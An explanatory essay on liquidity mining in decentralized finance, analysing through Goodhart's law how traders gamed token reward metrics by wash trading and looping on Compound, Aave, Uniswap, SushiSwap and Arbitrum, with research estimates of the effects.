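# Liquidity mining as a natural experiment in how adaptive agents game proxy metrics

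## What liquidity mining pays for, and what counts as gaming it

Liquidity mining is the practice of paying a financial project's own tokens to people who deposit, lend, borrow or trade on it, in proportion to some measured quantity. *Reap the Harvest on Blockchain* (Xu and Feng, 2022) traces its popularity to mid-2020, when the lending service Compound began giving its token to both lenders and borrowers, and other projects quickly copied the scheme. These projects wanted busy, dependable markets, but a program cannot pay for that directly, so they paid for things a program can count, such as dollars deposited, dollars borrowed, trades made or accounts opened. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that a project rewards in the hope that it tracks a goal that is harder to measure. Some users learned to raise the metrics without serving the goals. Because they did this on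 public ledgers, researchers can still count much of what happened.

### The parts of a crypto market

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and balances, and many independent computers keep identical copies of it. Some blockchains, most notably Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts, which run as written whenever someone sends them a transaction. *The Technology of Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (Auer, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) defines a protocol as one or more smart contracts that provide a financial service. A very small protocol might take ten coins from Ana and release them to Ben on the first of the month, with no bank holding the money in between.

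To use it, Ana needs an account, which is a pair of cryptographic keys and an address derived from them. Ethereum's documentation, *Ethereum accounts*, notes that creating one is free, and no proof of identity is required. Accounts are therefore pseudonymous, meaning that anyone can see an address's activity but not necessarily who owns it. If Ana opens fifty accounts, they look like fifty users.

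Many protocols issue a governance token, whose holders vote on matters such as the fees users pay. If a million tokens exist and Ana holds ten thousand, she has one percent of the votes. She can also sell her tokens, so a reward in governance tokens is worth their market price that day.

In a lending pool, depositors put coins into a common pot and earn interest when others borrow from it. A pseudonymous borrower could vanish, so every ordinary borrower must first lock up collateral worth more than the loan. The usual limit on borrowing is a "collateral factor" (Park and Stinner, 2024, *Phantom Liquidity in Decentralized Lending*). If the factor is 0.8 and Ben deposits $1,000 of ether, Ethereum's own currency, he can borrow at most $800. Interest rates rise automatically as borrowers take out a larger share of the pot.

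An automated exchange is a pool of two coins with a pricing rule. Everybody trades against the pool, so there is no list of buyers and sellers. Under the simplest common rule, the product of the two amounts must stay constant through each trade: x × y = k. For example, a pool of 100 ether and $200,000 in a stablecoin (a coin designed to hold the value of a dollar) has a product of 20 million and a price of $2,000 per ether. A buyer who takes out one ether leaves 99, so the dollars must rise to about $202,020, and she pays about $2,020 before fees. Traders call the $20 difference from the going price slippage. *SoK*, a survey of such exchanges by Xu, Paruch and colleagues (2021), describes how liquidity providers supply the coins, receive proportional shares of the pool, and collect fees from traders.

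### Why a new market pays its first users

In a pool ten times as deep, the same ether would cost $2,002. Traders therefore go where deposits are large, but depositors earn fees only where people trade. A new exchange has neither traders nor deposits, which makes it hard to attract either. A new lending pool has the same problem with lenders and borrowers.

Older two-sided businesses have solved this problem by spending money. Uber, as Park and Stinner note, often pays for discounts to both drivers and passengers itself. A protocol with no company in the middle has no margin to spend this way, but it can issue tokens. The hope is that early users become part-owners, that their activity brings in fee income, and that the income makes the tokens worth holding. Park and Stinner point out a weakness that is well known from contract theory. Someone who can sell the token at once has no lasting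 stake, and a small holder has little reason to think that his own conduct matters.

### The reward rule, and when faking pays

Most of these programmes share out tokens by the same arithmetic. The project sets aside a fixed number of tokens, R, for a day or a week. An agent i whose metric is m_i receives

R × m_i / Σm

where Σm is the sum of the metric over all agents. *A Game of NFTs* (2022), a study of trading in digital collectibles, gives this formula for the daily rewards at two marketplaces, with trading volume as the metric. Since R is fixed, one agent's larger share is everybody else's smaller one. Nothing in the formula depends on why an agent acted, or on whether two agents are the same person.

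Agents can be expected to follow such a rule closely, even when it rewards the wrong thing. *On Liquidity Mining for Uniswap v3* (2021) describes an equilibrium for a scheme that rewards deposits only within certain price ranges. In that equilibrium, providers spread their coins over the rewarded ranges in proportion to the rewards and put nothing elsewhere.

The cost of faking, c, is what an agent must spend to produce one more unit of the metric without the underlying value. If the R tokens are worth V dollars and the metric totals M, each unit earns V/M dollars, so faking is profitable for a small trader as long as V/M is greater than c.

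Suppose an exchange gives out tokens worth $100,000 a day in proportion to trading volume and charges a 1% fee on each trade. Honest traders, who would have traded anyway, trade $2 million a day, so each dollar of volume earns 5 cents. A trader who sells to his own second account pays 1 cent in fees per dollar traded and collects nearly 5 cents in tokens. This is wash trading, which raises volume without any real position changing hands. His trades also raise measured volume, M, which lowers the reward per dollar for everyone. If honest volume stays fixed and each wash trader keeps trading until another dollar of volume would gain him nothing, the market settles as follows.

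| Independent fakers | Total daily volume | Fake share | Reward per dollar traded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.0 million | 0% | 5.0 cents |
| 1 | $4.5 million | 55% | 2.2 cents |
| 2 | $6.5 million | 69% | 1.5 cents |
| 10 | $9.2 million | 78% | 1.1 cents |
| No limit | $10.0 million | 80% | 1.0 cent |

A lone faker limits his fake trades because each extra one reduces the reward on his earlier ones, and he makes a profit of about $30,600 a day. Competing fakers have less reason to limit theirs. With free entry, total volume rises to V/c, here $100,000 / 0.01 = $10 million, and the profit from faking disappears.

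In the bottom row, total volume would be $10 million whether honest trade were $1 million or $9 million, because fakers make up the difference. Once faking is profitable and entry is easy, volume depends on the size of the reward and the cost of faking, so it can't be used to measure honest use. If the token's price doubles, volume doubles too. A 5% fee would end the faking in this example, because the fee would then equal the reward per dollar traded even with only honest volume, but it would also drive off some honest traders.

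Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed prizes that contestants win in proportion to what they spend. *Bitcoin* (2018), which applies the model to the computers that compete for newly issued bitcoin, notes that most of the literature is about how much of the prize's value is lost to the contestants' spending. Entry costs affect that share. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) cites an early result that fewer contestants enter as the cost of entry rises, and a faker who needs capital or a well-written trading program faces such a cost. Real programmes may therefore fall somewhere in the middle of the table, with a few skilled operators making good money.

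Xu and Feng list "yield dilution risk" among the hazards of farming these rewards, since a large new deposit can cut the advertised return for everyone as soon as it arrives. *A Game of NFTs* calculated the profit of individual wash trades as rewards minus marketplace and transaction fees. Besides the trader's own volume, it offers two explanations for losses: a sudden drop in the token's price (V) or very high total volume that day (M). Wash traders pay their fees before they know either V or M.

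The value of c depends heavily on the metric. A fake trade costs a fee. If someone fakes a deposit by borrowing it back, it costs him the difference between the interest he pays and the interest he earns. A fake user costs little more than the fees for the transactions that make the account look active.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once a central bank uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the version most people quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that this slogan covers.

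The regressional variant requires only that the metric be noisy. If the metric is the goal plus a random error, selecting the highest scores also tends to select large positive errors. When the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of a top scorer's lead over the mean is due to error. A project that funds the pools with the largest dollar deposits will therefore choose some pools that are useful and some that rank high only because their coins jumped in price.

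In the extremal variant, the metric reaches values at which it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In the example pool above, the first tenfold increase in deposits saves the buyer of one ether about $18, and the next saves her less than $2. A deposit total that once tracked usefulness therefore stops doing so when it becomes very large.

The causal variant arises when the person in charge acts directly on the metric without changing its usual causes. Deposits in a lending pool normally grow because borrowers want loans and bid up the interest rate, but a project that pays for deposits directly can increase them without attracting any new borrowers.

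The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, such as a trader who sells a collectible back and forth between two accounts to collect a volume reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call the most common form a cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. In their model, the regulator gives the agent an added incentive to raise a metric, and the agent does so by a means the regulator overlooked. A token reward is such an incentive, and the overlooked means is often trading with a second account of one's own.

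Only the adversarial variant involves gaming, so a misleading metric is not in itself evidence of gaming. Total value locked, the market value of the assets deposited in a protocol, can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. It rises when coin prices rise, and it counts some money twice. If Ana deposits $100 of ether, receives a receipt token and deposits that token in a second protocol, the combined total for the two protocols is $200. *Piercing the Veil of TVL* (2024) proposes a replacement, total value redeemable, which leaves out such derivative and borrowed tokens. Auer and colleagues add that there is no standard procedure for deciding which assets to include in the total, which leaves room for both manipulation and honest disagreement.

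Pursuing a proxy does not always end badly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, limited resources and a proxy that counts only the first good. Maximising the proxy leads to a total value of about 4.25 regardless of the starting point. That is a disaster for someone who started with 3 of each good, but a slight improvement for someone who started with 2 of each. A new exchange with empty pools looks more like the second person. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on how far a proxy can be optimised before it stops helping. Selecting on the proxy stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, and becomes useless or harmful as extreme errors come to dominate. Wash trading is a worrying kind of error here because someone with two accounts can trade any amount between them, as long as they can pay the fees.

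### Fake deposits, and real ones that leave

Gaming, in the proper sense, means raising the metric without providing the service. Accounts of liquidity mining often use the word more loosely, for any programme that ended in disappointment. Park and Stinner's comparison with Uber helps to show the difference. A driver who books himself as a passenger collects both the driver's and the passenger's bonus for a ride that nobody else could have taken. The lending equivalent is phantom liquidity, in which an owner deposits $100, borrows back $80 of the same coin, and earns rewards on both, while other users gain access to only $20. Wash trading is also gaming in this sense.

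A driver who carries real passengers until the bonus ends and then quits has still provided the rides. Similarly, deposits that leave when rewards end, known as mercenary capital, lower slippage or fund loans while they are there. Park and Stinner found that deposits and borrowing on the two largest lending protocols rose when rewards began or increased and fell when rewards shrank or stopped. A project that wanted a permanent market has reason to be disappointed by that, but its depositors did what they were paid to do. The project's mistake was to reward current deposits and expect them to stay after the rewards ended.

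Projects hope that liquidity providers will stay after the rewards end because the ordinary trading fees are worth having. This is hard to demonstrate, since it means showing that people did not leave. *Causal Effects of Protocol-Fee Changes on Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2026) tested for withdrawals after a different kind of pay cut, in which an exchange keeps a share of the trading fees that would otherwise go to liquidity providers. It compared 779 pools where the fee changed with 303 similar pools where it did not, over the eight weeks before and after the change, and detected no average withdrawal. But for active liquidity, the range of uncertainty runs from a fall of roughly two thirds to a rise of roughly 40%, so the study could have missed a substantial exodus.

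The headline metric doesn't show whether anyone else could use the deposits or trades while the reward ran, or how much remained after it ended. An observer needs to know both to sort a programme into one of these outcomes.

### How far the record is a natural experiment

The term "natural experiment" has no settled meaning. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any event outside the researcher's control that exposes some groups more than others. One example is Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, which evaluators judged against trends in England. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, also requires that the researcher neither design nor carry out the assignment, that the researcher not know its mechanism, and that an external factor give it an element of chance. She argues that even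 then, a natural experiment differs in kind from a randomised one.

Liquidity mining easily meets the broad definition. Projects publish their reward rules, token holders change them by votes on known dates, and the ledger records every transaction before and after each change. Park and Stinner used data on 3.4 million interactions by 474,274 addresses. They identified 135 changes to the rewards for particular coins, on 12 dates, and compared the two weeks before each change with the two weeks after. Augustin, Chen-Zhang and Shin (2024), in *Reaching for Yield in Decentralized Financial Markets*, studied 262 reward pools on the exchange PancakeSwap and identified votes that changed one pool's reward but left its competitors' rewards nearly unchanged. Relative to the competitors, flows into the pool rose by 18 to 19% after an increase and fell by 10 to 13% after a cut.

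The record falls short of the stricter standard because token holders, rather than an external source of chance, decide which pools get a larger reward, and they consider past results. Augustin and colleagues found that vote-driven changes in yield were higher for pools with higher past trading fees and lower for those with higher past returns. A pool whose reward goes up may therefore have been about to grow anyway. Comparing it with a competing pool is also imperfect, because when a deposit moves from one to the other, the difference between them changes by twice the amount moved.

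The size of the treatment also changes over time, because a vote fixes the number of tokens but not their market price. In a boom, the value of the reward, the dollar value of deposits and the appetite for risk tend to rise together, so a researcher cannot easily tell what caused a rise in deposits.

Public transactions don't reveal traders' intentions either, so researchers have to infer them. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) identified $159 million of manipulated volume and treats the figure as a lower bound because its detection thresholds were deliberately cautious. Looser thresholds would have caught more wash trades, but they would also have flagged some honest short-term traders who happened to trade with the same partner twice.

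Finally, spectacular failures attract more papers and press coverage than programmes that drew modest deposits and ended quietly, so a tally of well-known cases will tend to overstate how often gaming succeeds. Comparing a single programme before and after a dated rule change is less prone to this bias, though researchers still choose which programmes to study.

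## Compound and Aave: rewards for both lending and borrowing

Compound's token holders replaced its reward rule less than three weeks after the first payouts, so the ledger records how users responded to two rules in quick succession. The Block's *Compound outlines plan for distributing its governance token to DeFi protocol users* (2020) described the first rule on 28 May, before payouts began. Compound would place about 4.2 million of its COMP tokens in a reserve and release half a token with each new Ethereum block, or batch of transactions. Each coin on Compound has its own lending pool, called a market, and each market's share of the tokens would depend on how much interest its borrowers were paying. Within a market, half would go to depositors and half to borrowers, in proportion to their balances.

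Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, explained the weighting in CoinDesk's *Compound Changes COMP Distribution Rules Following 'Yield Farming' Frenzy* (2020). COMP carries votes, and he reasoned that people who pay or earn a lot of interest have "skin in the game". What users did after launch did not depend on a flaw in the code. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) had audited the code before launch and found no security problems. Its auditors checked that each user would receive the tokens due under the rule, and they ruled out an attack in which someone borrows a huge sum for an instant to claim extra tokens.

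Compound began paying out COMP on 15 June 2020, at a planned rate of 2,880 a day. Blocks arrived faster than Compound had assumed, so the actual rate was nearer 3,300 until a vote lowered the amount per block, as Chen explained in *Compound Proposal 010*. On the first day, a co-founder of Instadapp, which makes tools for protocols like Compound, posted that he was earning more in COMP than he was paying in interest. He had deposited one stablecoin, DAI, and borrowed another, USDT. Within the week, an Instadapp tool let anyone do the same on a larger scale, according to The Defiant's *$COMP Frenzy Continues With Leveraged Yield Farming and Coinbase Listing*. A user with 100 DAI could end up lending 300 DAI and borrowing 200 USDT.

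### How looping works

The technique is looping: depositing an asset, borrowing against it, and depositing the loan again. The simplest version uses one coin throughout. Let D be the owner's stake and k the collateral factor. The owner deposits D, borrows kD, deposits that, borrows k²D, and so on. The deposits add up to

D + kD + k²D + … = D / (1 − k)

and the loans to kD / (1 − k). With a stake of $100 and a collateral factor of 0.75, the pool's figures change as follows.

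| Times the owner re-deposits | Deposits | Loans | Left for others to borrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 | $175 | $75 | $100 |
| 3 | $273 | $173 | $100 |
| 6 | $347 | $247 | $100 |
| No limit | $400 | $300 | $100 |

A program that rewards both deposits and loans counts the last row as $700 of activity, but the amount other users can borrow is still $100, the same as before the first loop.

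In practice, users borrow less than the limit allows. Borrowers pay a higher interest rate than depositors earn, so debt grows faster than deposits, and a position at the limit would soon exceed it. Anyone can then repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation.

Each looped dollar earns rewards twice, once as a loan and once as a deposit. The cost of this fake activity is the gap between the borrowing and deposit rates. In the week of the launch, a Compound newsletter listed USDT rates of 17% for borrowers and 11% for depositors. Looping was therefore profitable if a year's rewards on the extra loan and deposit exceeded 6 cents per looped dollar. Santiment's *The COMP effect* put the yield from farming COMP with USDT at 165% a year.

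Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquidations*, searched Compound's records up to early September 2020 for loops of this kind. They found 2,141 accounts using them, with more than $600 million of deposits, about half of the protocol's total. The largest depositor had $342 million of deposits and $247 million of loans. They estimated that this user had put in only $55 million of their own money, by tracing which deposits came from earlier loans. Subtracting loans from deposits gives $95 million instead, which would still mean that nearly three quarters of the deposits were borrowed.

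Subtracting loans from deposits is also the obvious way to correct the metric, since the result is $100 in every row of the table. The data site DefiLlama excludes borrowed coins from total value locked by default. But this excludes honest loans too, so a pool that had lent every dollar to people who needed it would score zero.

### Why farmers chose BAT

Looping explains why deposits and loans rose together, but not why they rose in such unlikely markets. At the start of June, according to Compound's *COMP Distribution, Hack Money Recap, Constant Q&A* (2020), users had deposited about $133 million and borrowed about $20 million across all markets. USDT was a minor coin on Compound, with $1 million of deposits on 10 June. Within days of the launch, its deposits had reached nearly $100 million, and its users were collecting almost 80% of the COMP being distributed.

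Token holders responded with Proposals 8 and 9, which adjusted USDT's reserve factor, the share of interest that a pool keeps instead of passing on to depositors. According to Santiment, farmers then tried other coins and settled on the Basic Attention Token (BAT), which the Brave web browser uses to reward people for viewing advertisements. Compound's BAT deposits grew from just under $2 million on 15 June to $333 million by 30 June.

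High interest rates attracted farmers because the original rule gave more tokens to markets that generated more interest. Suppose that two markets each have $100 million of loans, one at 3% interest and the other at 30%. The second market receives ten times as many tokens. A 30% rate would normally drive borrowers away, but the borrowers and depositors are largely the same people. If the pool keeps a tenth of the interest, farmers who own the whole market pay $30 million a year and get $27 million back. Their net cost is $3 million, compared with $300,000 at the 3% rate. At the 30 June price, the COMP distributed in a year was worth more than $220 million.

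Farmers could also raise the interest rate themselves by borrowing more of the pool. This was easiest in a small market with few other depositors to share the interest. Leshner's team had treated interest as evidence of commitment because paying it is normally expensive, but it isn't expensive for a borrower who also receives it as a depositor.

Some figures from that fortnight overstate how much BAT was involved. CryptoSlate's *Latest Compound proposal aims to resolve issue soaking up 80% of BAT's liquid supply* compared $319 million of deposits with a liquid supply of $391 million. But a coin counts as a new deposit each time somebody borrows it and deposits it again. According to CoinDesk (2020), deposits were $324 million and loans $292 million at about the same time, so the pool held only about $32 million of BAT.

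### Proposal 11 and the move to DAI

About a week into the programme, Compound's staff drafted Proposal 11, which would allocate COMP to markets by the dollar value of their loans, regardless of interest rates. Each market's tokens would still go half to depositors and half to borrowers. The vote closed on 30 June with 771,804 COMP in favour and less than one against, and the rule took effect on 2 July.

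The BAT market emptied almost at once. Deposits fell from $324 million to $155 million on Thursday and to $24 million by Sunday. Loans fell from $292 million to $126 million and then to $2 million. Only the reward had changed between Wednesday and Sunday, which strongly suggests that the borrowers had no other use for BAT.

Much of the activity moved to DAI. CoinDesk's *There Are More DAI on Compound Now Than There Are DAI in the World* (2020) reported that DAI deposits rose from $42 million on Wednesday to 401 million DAI on Thursday, although only 148 million DAI existed. Looping was the most likely explanation. Another Instadapp co-founder had told CoinDesk that the new rule would "make it harder to game the system". On the day it took effect, Instadapp advertised a one-click switch from USDT debt to DAI debt, so users could pay less interest and earn more COMP.

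Aldasoro reported in *Yield Farming Explosion Causes Parts of DeFi to Crack* that, less than a week after the change, DAI deposits and loans totaled $1.4 billion. The BAT market had reached about $615 million on the same measure. In August, ForkLog (2020) put DAI deposits at $1.2 billion, of which $973 million was lent out, when about 408 million DAI existed.

Proposal 11 thus removed the reason to push up interest rates. It also made the protocol safer, because farmers moved from a volatile coin to one designed to stay at a dollar. But it didn't fix the larger fault, which was that farmers could earn two rewards by borrowing from themselves. Doing so was cheaper in a market with low interest.

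The new rule also affected people who had never used Compound. Farmers needed some DAI of their own to start a loop. According to the August figures, about $230 million of DAI sat unlent in the pool, more than half of all DAI. Demand from farmers pushed DAI's price from about $1.004 through most of June to $1.02 in early July, with spikes close to $1.03. This matters to anyone who owes DAI against other collateral, but not to a looper who deposits and borrows the same coin. Perez and colleagues found that liquidations jumped on 29 July, when DAI strayed from its peg, and observed that farmers had helped to cause the price swings that led to their own liquidations.

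By early 2021, the DAI market was receiving more than 70% of all COMP, according to the governance newsletter Tally. Proposal 33 ended the automatic link between rewards and borrowing and let token holders set each market's reward by hand. Proposal 35 then cut the rewards for DAI and USDT. Another proposal, published on Tally, gave depositors and borrowers separate reward rates. Its author complained that equal rates had made the cost of borrowing some coins negative. With separate rates, token holders could reward depositors and give borrowers nothing, which removes half of a looper's reward.

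By then the programme had also done poorly at finding committed voters. Gauntlet, which advises protocols on risk, noted four months after launch that much of the COMP had ended up on centralised exchanges. In 2022, according to The Defiant, the sponsor of a successful proposal to cut the rewards complained that most recipients sold their COMP instantly.

### How much of the lending was phantom

Park and Stinner's study covers both Compound and its main rival, Aave, from their launches to February 2023. Aave began a similar programme in April 2021 and ended it in May 2022. Together, the protocols paid out tokens worth $638 million.

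To find people who borrowed only for the rewards, Park and Stinner looked for behaviour with no other plausible motive. Borrowing against a volatile coin to buy more of it can be a bet on its price, so it is not always an attempt to farm rewards. *DeFi Lending* (2026), a Bank of Canada study of Aave, found many users still borrowing recursively in this way. Someone who deposits and borrows dollar stablecoins is making no such bet, and he pays more interest than he earns and has less cash than he started with.

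They therefore counted an account as a "yield-seeker" if it held only stablecoin deposits and stablecoin loans. They also counted the accounts of the ten largest yield aggregators, which are funds run by programs that move customers' coins to wherever returns are highest. Of 4,138 aggregator addresses, 177 had used the two protocols. The definition probably misses people who looped volatile coins for the rewards, as in the BAT market, and it includes some aggregators that only deposited.

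While rewards ran, these accounts supplied an average of 18% of deposits and took 31% of loans. When there were no rewards, their share of deposits was 3% on Compound and 1% on Aave, which is good evidence that the definition correctly identifies yield-seekers. In February 2023, just ten addresses held 98% of the yield-seekers' money on Compound. The largest position belonged to a fund at the aggregator Yearn Finance, which had used $54 million of customers' money to take out $111 million of loans.

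Yield-seekers borrowed back 69% of what they deposited, weighted by size. Park and Stinner estimate that phantom liquidity averaged about 25% of deposits in stablecoin pools during the reward periods. In the DAI pools, it peaked at 64% on Compound and 62% on Aave. The share across all coins must have been lower, at about 12%, because yield-seekers made only 18% of all deposits and borrowed back 69% of that.

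Yield-seekers moved quickly at Aave too. Their deposits rose from $39 million to $1.22 billion in the ten days after its programme began. When either Compound or Aave cut its rewards, yield-seekers withdrew about a fifth of their deposits within two weeks.

On Compound and Aave, the launch of a rewards programme multiplied deposits by about 3.5 compared with pools whose rewards did not change. Later increases in rewards had no detectable effect on deposits but raised loans by about 30%. Park and Stinner left out Compound's first two and a half weeks because the rules were changing too fast for a two-week comparison, so these estimates exclude the BAT episode.

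In an independent study, *Decentralized lending and its users*, Saengchote (2022) examined Compound up to June 2021 and found that rewards raised the demand for loans in seven of ten coins but had little effect on net deposits. The deposit result is compatible with Park and Stinner's findings, because he measured daily flows, and they found no clear effect on those either. A programme can raise deposits to a new level in a few days without changing the flow on an ordinary day. Saengchote also found that borrowers re-deposited about 11% of loans on Compound within a day. That figure is a share of the number of loans, and large accounts re-deposited more often than small ones, so the share by value was probably higher.

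### Whether other users lost out

Other users of a pool can benefit even when a quarter of its deposits are phantom. Park and Stinner calculated that these users came out $47 million ahead.

The argument depends on utilisation, the share of a pool's deposits that borrowers have taken out, because interest rates rise with it. A looper adds to both deposits and loans, so he can move utilisation either way. Suppose that other users have deposited $1,000 and borrowed $900, and the looper from the table arrives with his $400 of deposits and $300 of loans. Utilisation falls from 90% to 86%, so everyone's interest rate falls. If the others had borrowed only $500, he would have raised utilisation from 50% to 57%. In general, a looper lowers rates if his ratio of loans to deposits is lower than that of the other users combined.

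Both cases occurred in Compound's DAI pool. Without the yield-seekers, utilisation would have been 16 percentage points higher on 1 February 2021 and 21 points lower on 1 February 2023.

Park and Stinner removed the yield-seekers' balances from each pool on each day, recalculated interest rates with the pool's formula, and applied those rates to everyone else. Without the yield-seekers, utilisation would have been on average 3.7 percentage points higher on Compound and 2 points higher on Aave. Their activity had therefore, on the whole, lowered interest rates, which saved other borrowers $649 million and cost other depositors $602 million.

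Depositors' interest comes out of borrowers' payments, but borrowers saved more than depositors lost, partly because the pool keeps a share of those payments as a reserve. This share, the reserve factor, is typically 5 to 20%, so when borrowers pay $100 less, depositors receive only $80 to $95 less and the reserve receives $5 to $20 less. The $47 million gain is about 7% of what borrowers saved, which is within that range. Interest passing between farmers and other users also affects the gain, but much of it probably came from money that would otherwise have gone to reserves for covering bad loans.

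The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, which Park and Stinner acknowledge, that nobody else would have behaved differently without the farmers. Some pools would then have been close to fully lent. In a few cases the calculation gave utilisation above 100%, so they capped it there. Rates rise by 50 to 300 percentage points between a pool's target utilisation and full utilisation. Few borrowers would have kept their loans open at such rates, and new depositors would have rushed in to earn them. The sums of $602 million and $649 million are therefore likely to be too high, and the $47 million difference between them is small enough that it could easily change sign.

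Individual results also varied widely around the average. In slides from September 2024, Park and Stinner reported that 54% of the other addresses lost money. The largest gain was $38 million and the largest loss was $18 million.

The benefit comes to about $7 for every $100 of the $638 million in rewards. That is a poor return if the aim was cheaper loans, but the rewards were not simply wasted, because other users received most of them.

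More seriously, the calculation covers interest but omits the rewards that farmers took from other users. Each pool distributed a fixed number of tokens. With 18% of deposits and 31% of loans, and rewards split about evenly between the two sides, farmers would have collected roughly a quarter of the tokens, or $160 million. The true figure may well be higher, because they concentrated on the pools with the largest rewards. If nobody else had behaved differently, as the study assumes, those tokens would have gone to the other users, who would have been more than $100 million better off without the farmers.

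## Uniswap, SushiSwap and Arbitrum: rewards for deposits

A deposit in an automated exchange is harder to fake than one in a lending pool, because the exchange makes no loans, so the owner cannot borrow the coins back. While the coins are in the pool, anyone can trade against them. Exchanges that paid for deposits therefore mostly got real ones, but depositors withdrew much of the money when the rewards fell.

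### How SushiSwap moved Uniswap's deposits

In August 2020 Uniswap was the largest exchange of this kind, but had no token of its own. It held $200 million in deposits late that month, according to Glassnode's *Sushi vs. Unicorn*. Then an anonymous developer known as Chef Nomi copied Uniswap's open-source code to create a rival called SushiSwap (Morris and Hackett, 2020, *Is the SushiSwap saga a preview of a new wave of crypto*). SushiSwap's pools started empty, and Chef Nomi planned to fill them with Uniswap's deposits. The scheme worked as follows for a depositor like Ana.

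1. Ana puts 10 ether and $20,000 into a Uniswap pool and receives receipt tokens. If she has supplied a tenth of the pool, she gets a tenth of the receipts. Whoever holds them can exchange them for a tenth of the pool at any time.
2. She places the receipts in a SushiSwap contract called MasterChef, which pays her in SUSHI, the new exchange's token. Her coins stay at Uniswap, where traders continue to use them and pay her fees.
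3. On migration day, SushiSwap's contract redeems all the receipts it holds, and Uniswap's contracts release the coins.
4. SushiSwap's contract puts the coins into matching pools on SushiSwap, and Ana now owns a share of one of those.

Anyone who wanted to stay with Uniswap had to take their receipts back before migration day. Uniswap could not stop the migration, because its code releases coins to whoever presents the receipts.

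For the first two weeks, the scheme increased deposits on Uniswap, because people needed them to earn SUSHI. According to the crypto exchange Gemini, deposits rose from $300 million to $1.8 billion. The Defiant's *SushiSwap's Vampire Scheme* reported $1.3 billion at stake less than two days before the migration to SushiSwap, which finished on 9 September. According to Gemini, $810 million moved, about 55% of Uniswap's liquidity. The Block's *SushiSwap initiates migration of over $800M in liquidity funds from Uniswap* put the share at nearly 60%.

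These figures imply that Uniswap kept between $530 million and $660 million, about three times what it had held in late August. Russo (2020), in *SushiSwap Drains Uniswap Liquidity. Still, Everyone Won*, described the episode as something like DeFi's first hostile takeover, but Uniswap ended up larger than before.

### Uniswap's own rewards

A week later, Uniswap introduced its own token, UNI, and airdropped some to past users. From 18 September it also paid UNI to depositors in four large pools. These rewards were scheduled to end on 17 November, and just before then Uniswap had about $3.4 billion in liquidity.

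*Trade or Trick?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which uses transaction records up to 6 December 2020, reports liquidity of over $1.6 billion and trading of over $200 million a day. If those figures date from the end of the records, liquidity had fallen by about half from its November total within three weeks. It was still eight times its late August level, partly because coin prices had risen.

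Trading fees help explain why so much stayed. Uniswap charged traders 0.3% and passed all of it to depositors, so $200 million of daily trades produced about $600,000 a day. That is a return of nearly 14% a year on $1.6 billion of deposits, but it would have been little more than 6% on $3.4 billion. Each withdrawal raises the return for those who remain, so deposits should shrink only until the return is high enough to keep the rest. Depositors also need some return to cover what Xu and colleagues call divergence loss. When the two coins' relative price moves, a share of the pool can end up worth less than the coins would have been outside it.

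On this account, a reward raises deposits above the level that trading can support, and they fall back to that level after the reward ends. How many deposits remain months later depends mainly on whether trading grew in the meantime.

### How long farmers stay

SushiSwap's MasterChef contract became a template for hundreds of smaller projects. In *All Hail MasterChef*, Nansen, a company that analyses blockchain data, used the copies to measure how long people keep their money in a new farm. It found almost 400 contracts with "Chef" in the name and kept those that users had called at least 500 times, excluding SushiSwap's own. The remaining contracts, about 28 in total, had about 40,000 entries and exits by 33,882 addresses.

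Of the users who entered a farm on the day it launched, 42% left within 24 hours. Another 16% or so left within 48 hours, and by the third day about 70% had gone. Half of all users stayed no longer than 15 days, while 13% of addresses still had money in the contracts. Nansen attributes the early departures to rewards that shrink with each block and are split among more and more users.

The measurement is fairly crude. Nansen counted any token entering a contract as a deposit and any token leaving as a withdrawal, so a user who collected a reward but kept his stake in place could look like one who had left. It also counted addresses, not dollars. Many of these farms were probably minor projects with little to offer once the rewards shrank, and their users may have been quicker to leave than Uniswap's. About 11 addresses entered at least six of the farms within five days of launch.

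### Arbitrum's grants

Better evidence comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records the results on Ethereum. In autumn 2023, holders of its ARB token voted to give ARB to projects on the chain to pass on to users. The Short-Term Incentive Program (STIP) and a supplementary round gave about 71 million ARB, worth some $85 million, to about 55 projects. Most of the payments ran from November 2023 to March 2024.

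Coin prices rose that winter, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the programme's effect. OpenBlock, a data firm, found that trading volume on the funded exchanges had risen by 690% by the end of the STIP, but volume also rose, by 274%, in Uniswap's pools on Arbitrum, which OpenBlock used for comparison.

ARDC, a research committee working for Arbitrum's token holders, used synthetic controls to separate the effect of the rewards from that of the market. For each funded project, it built a weighted mix of unfunded projects whose combined deposits had followed the same path as the funded project's before the rewards began. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after that point. Balancer's deposits rose by $45 million during the programme, but the median estimated effect of the rewards was $17.6 million. Balancer had received ARB worth $1.44 million, so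 each dollar of rewards added an estimated $12 or so of deposits.

ARDC studied five exchanges this way, then applied the method to five yield aggregators. The first five rows below are the exchanges. Deposits are in millions of dollars.

| Project | Start of rewards | End of rewards | About a month later | Deposits added per dollar of rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancer | 111 | 156 | 90 | $12 |
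| Camelot | 82 | 136 | 106 | $12 |
| Trader Joe | 27.5 | 42.4 | 28.3 | $2 |
| WOOFi | 4.5 | 12.6 | 5.9 | $7 |
| Ramses | 8.2 | 10.7 | 12.5 | No clear effect |
| Gamma | 17.7 | 38.0 | 20.5 | $18 |
| Jones DAO | 15.6 | 25.2 | 12.8 | $5 |
| Solv | 71.3 | 106.1 | 89.7 | $103 |
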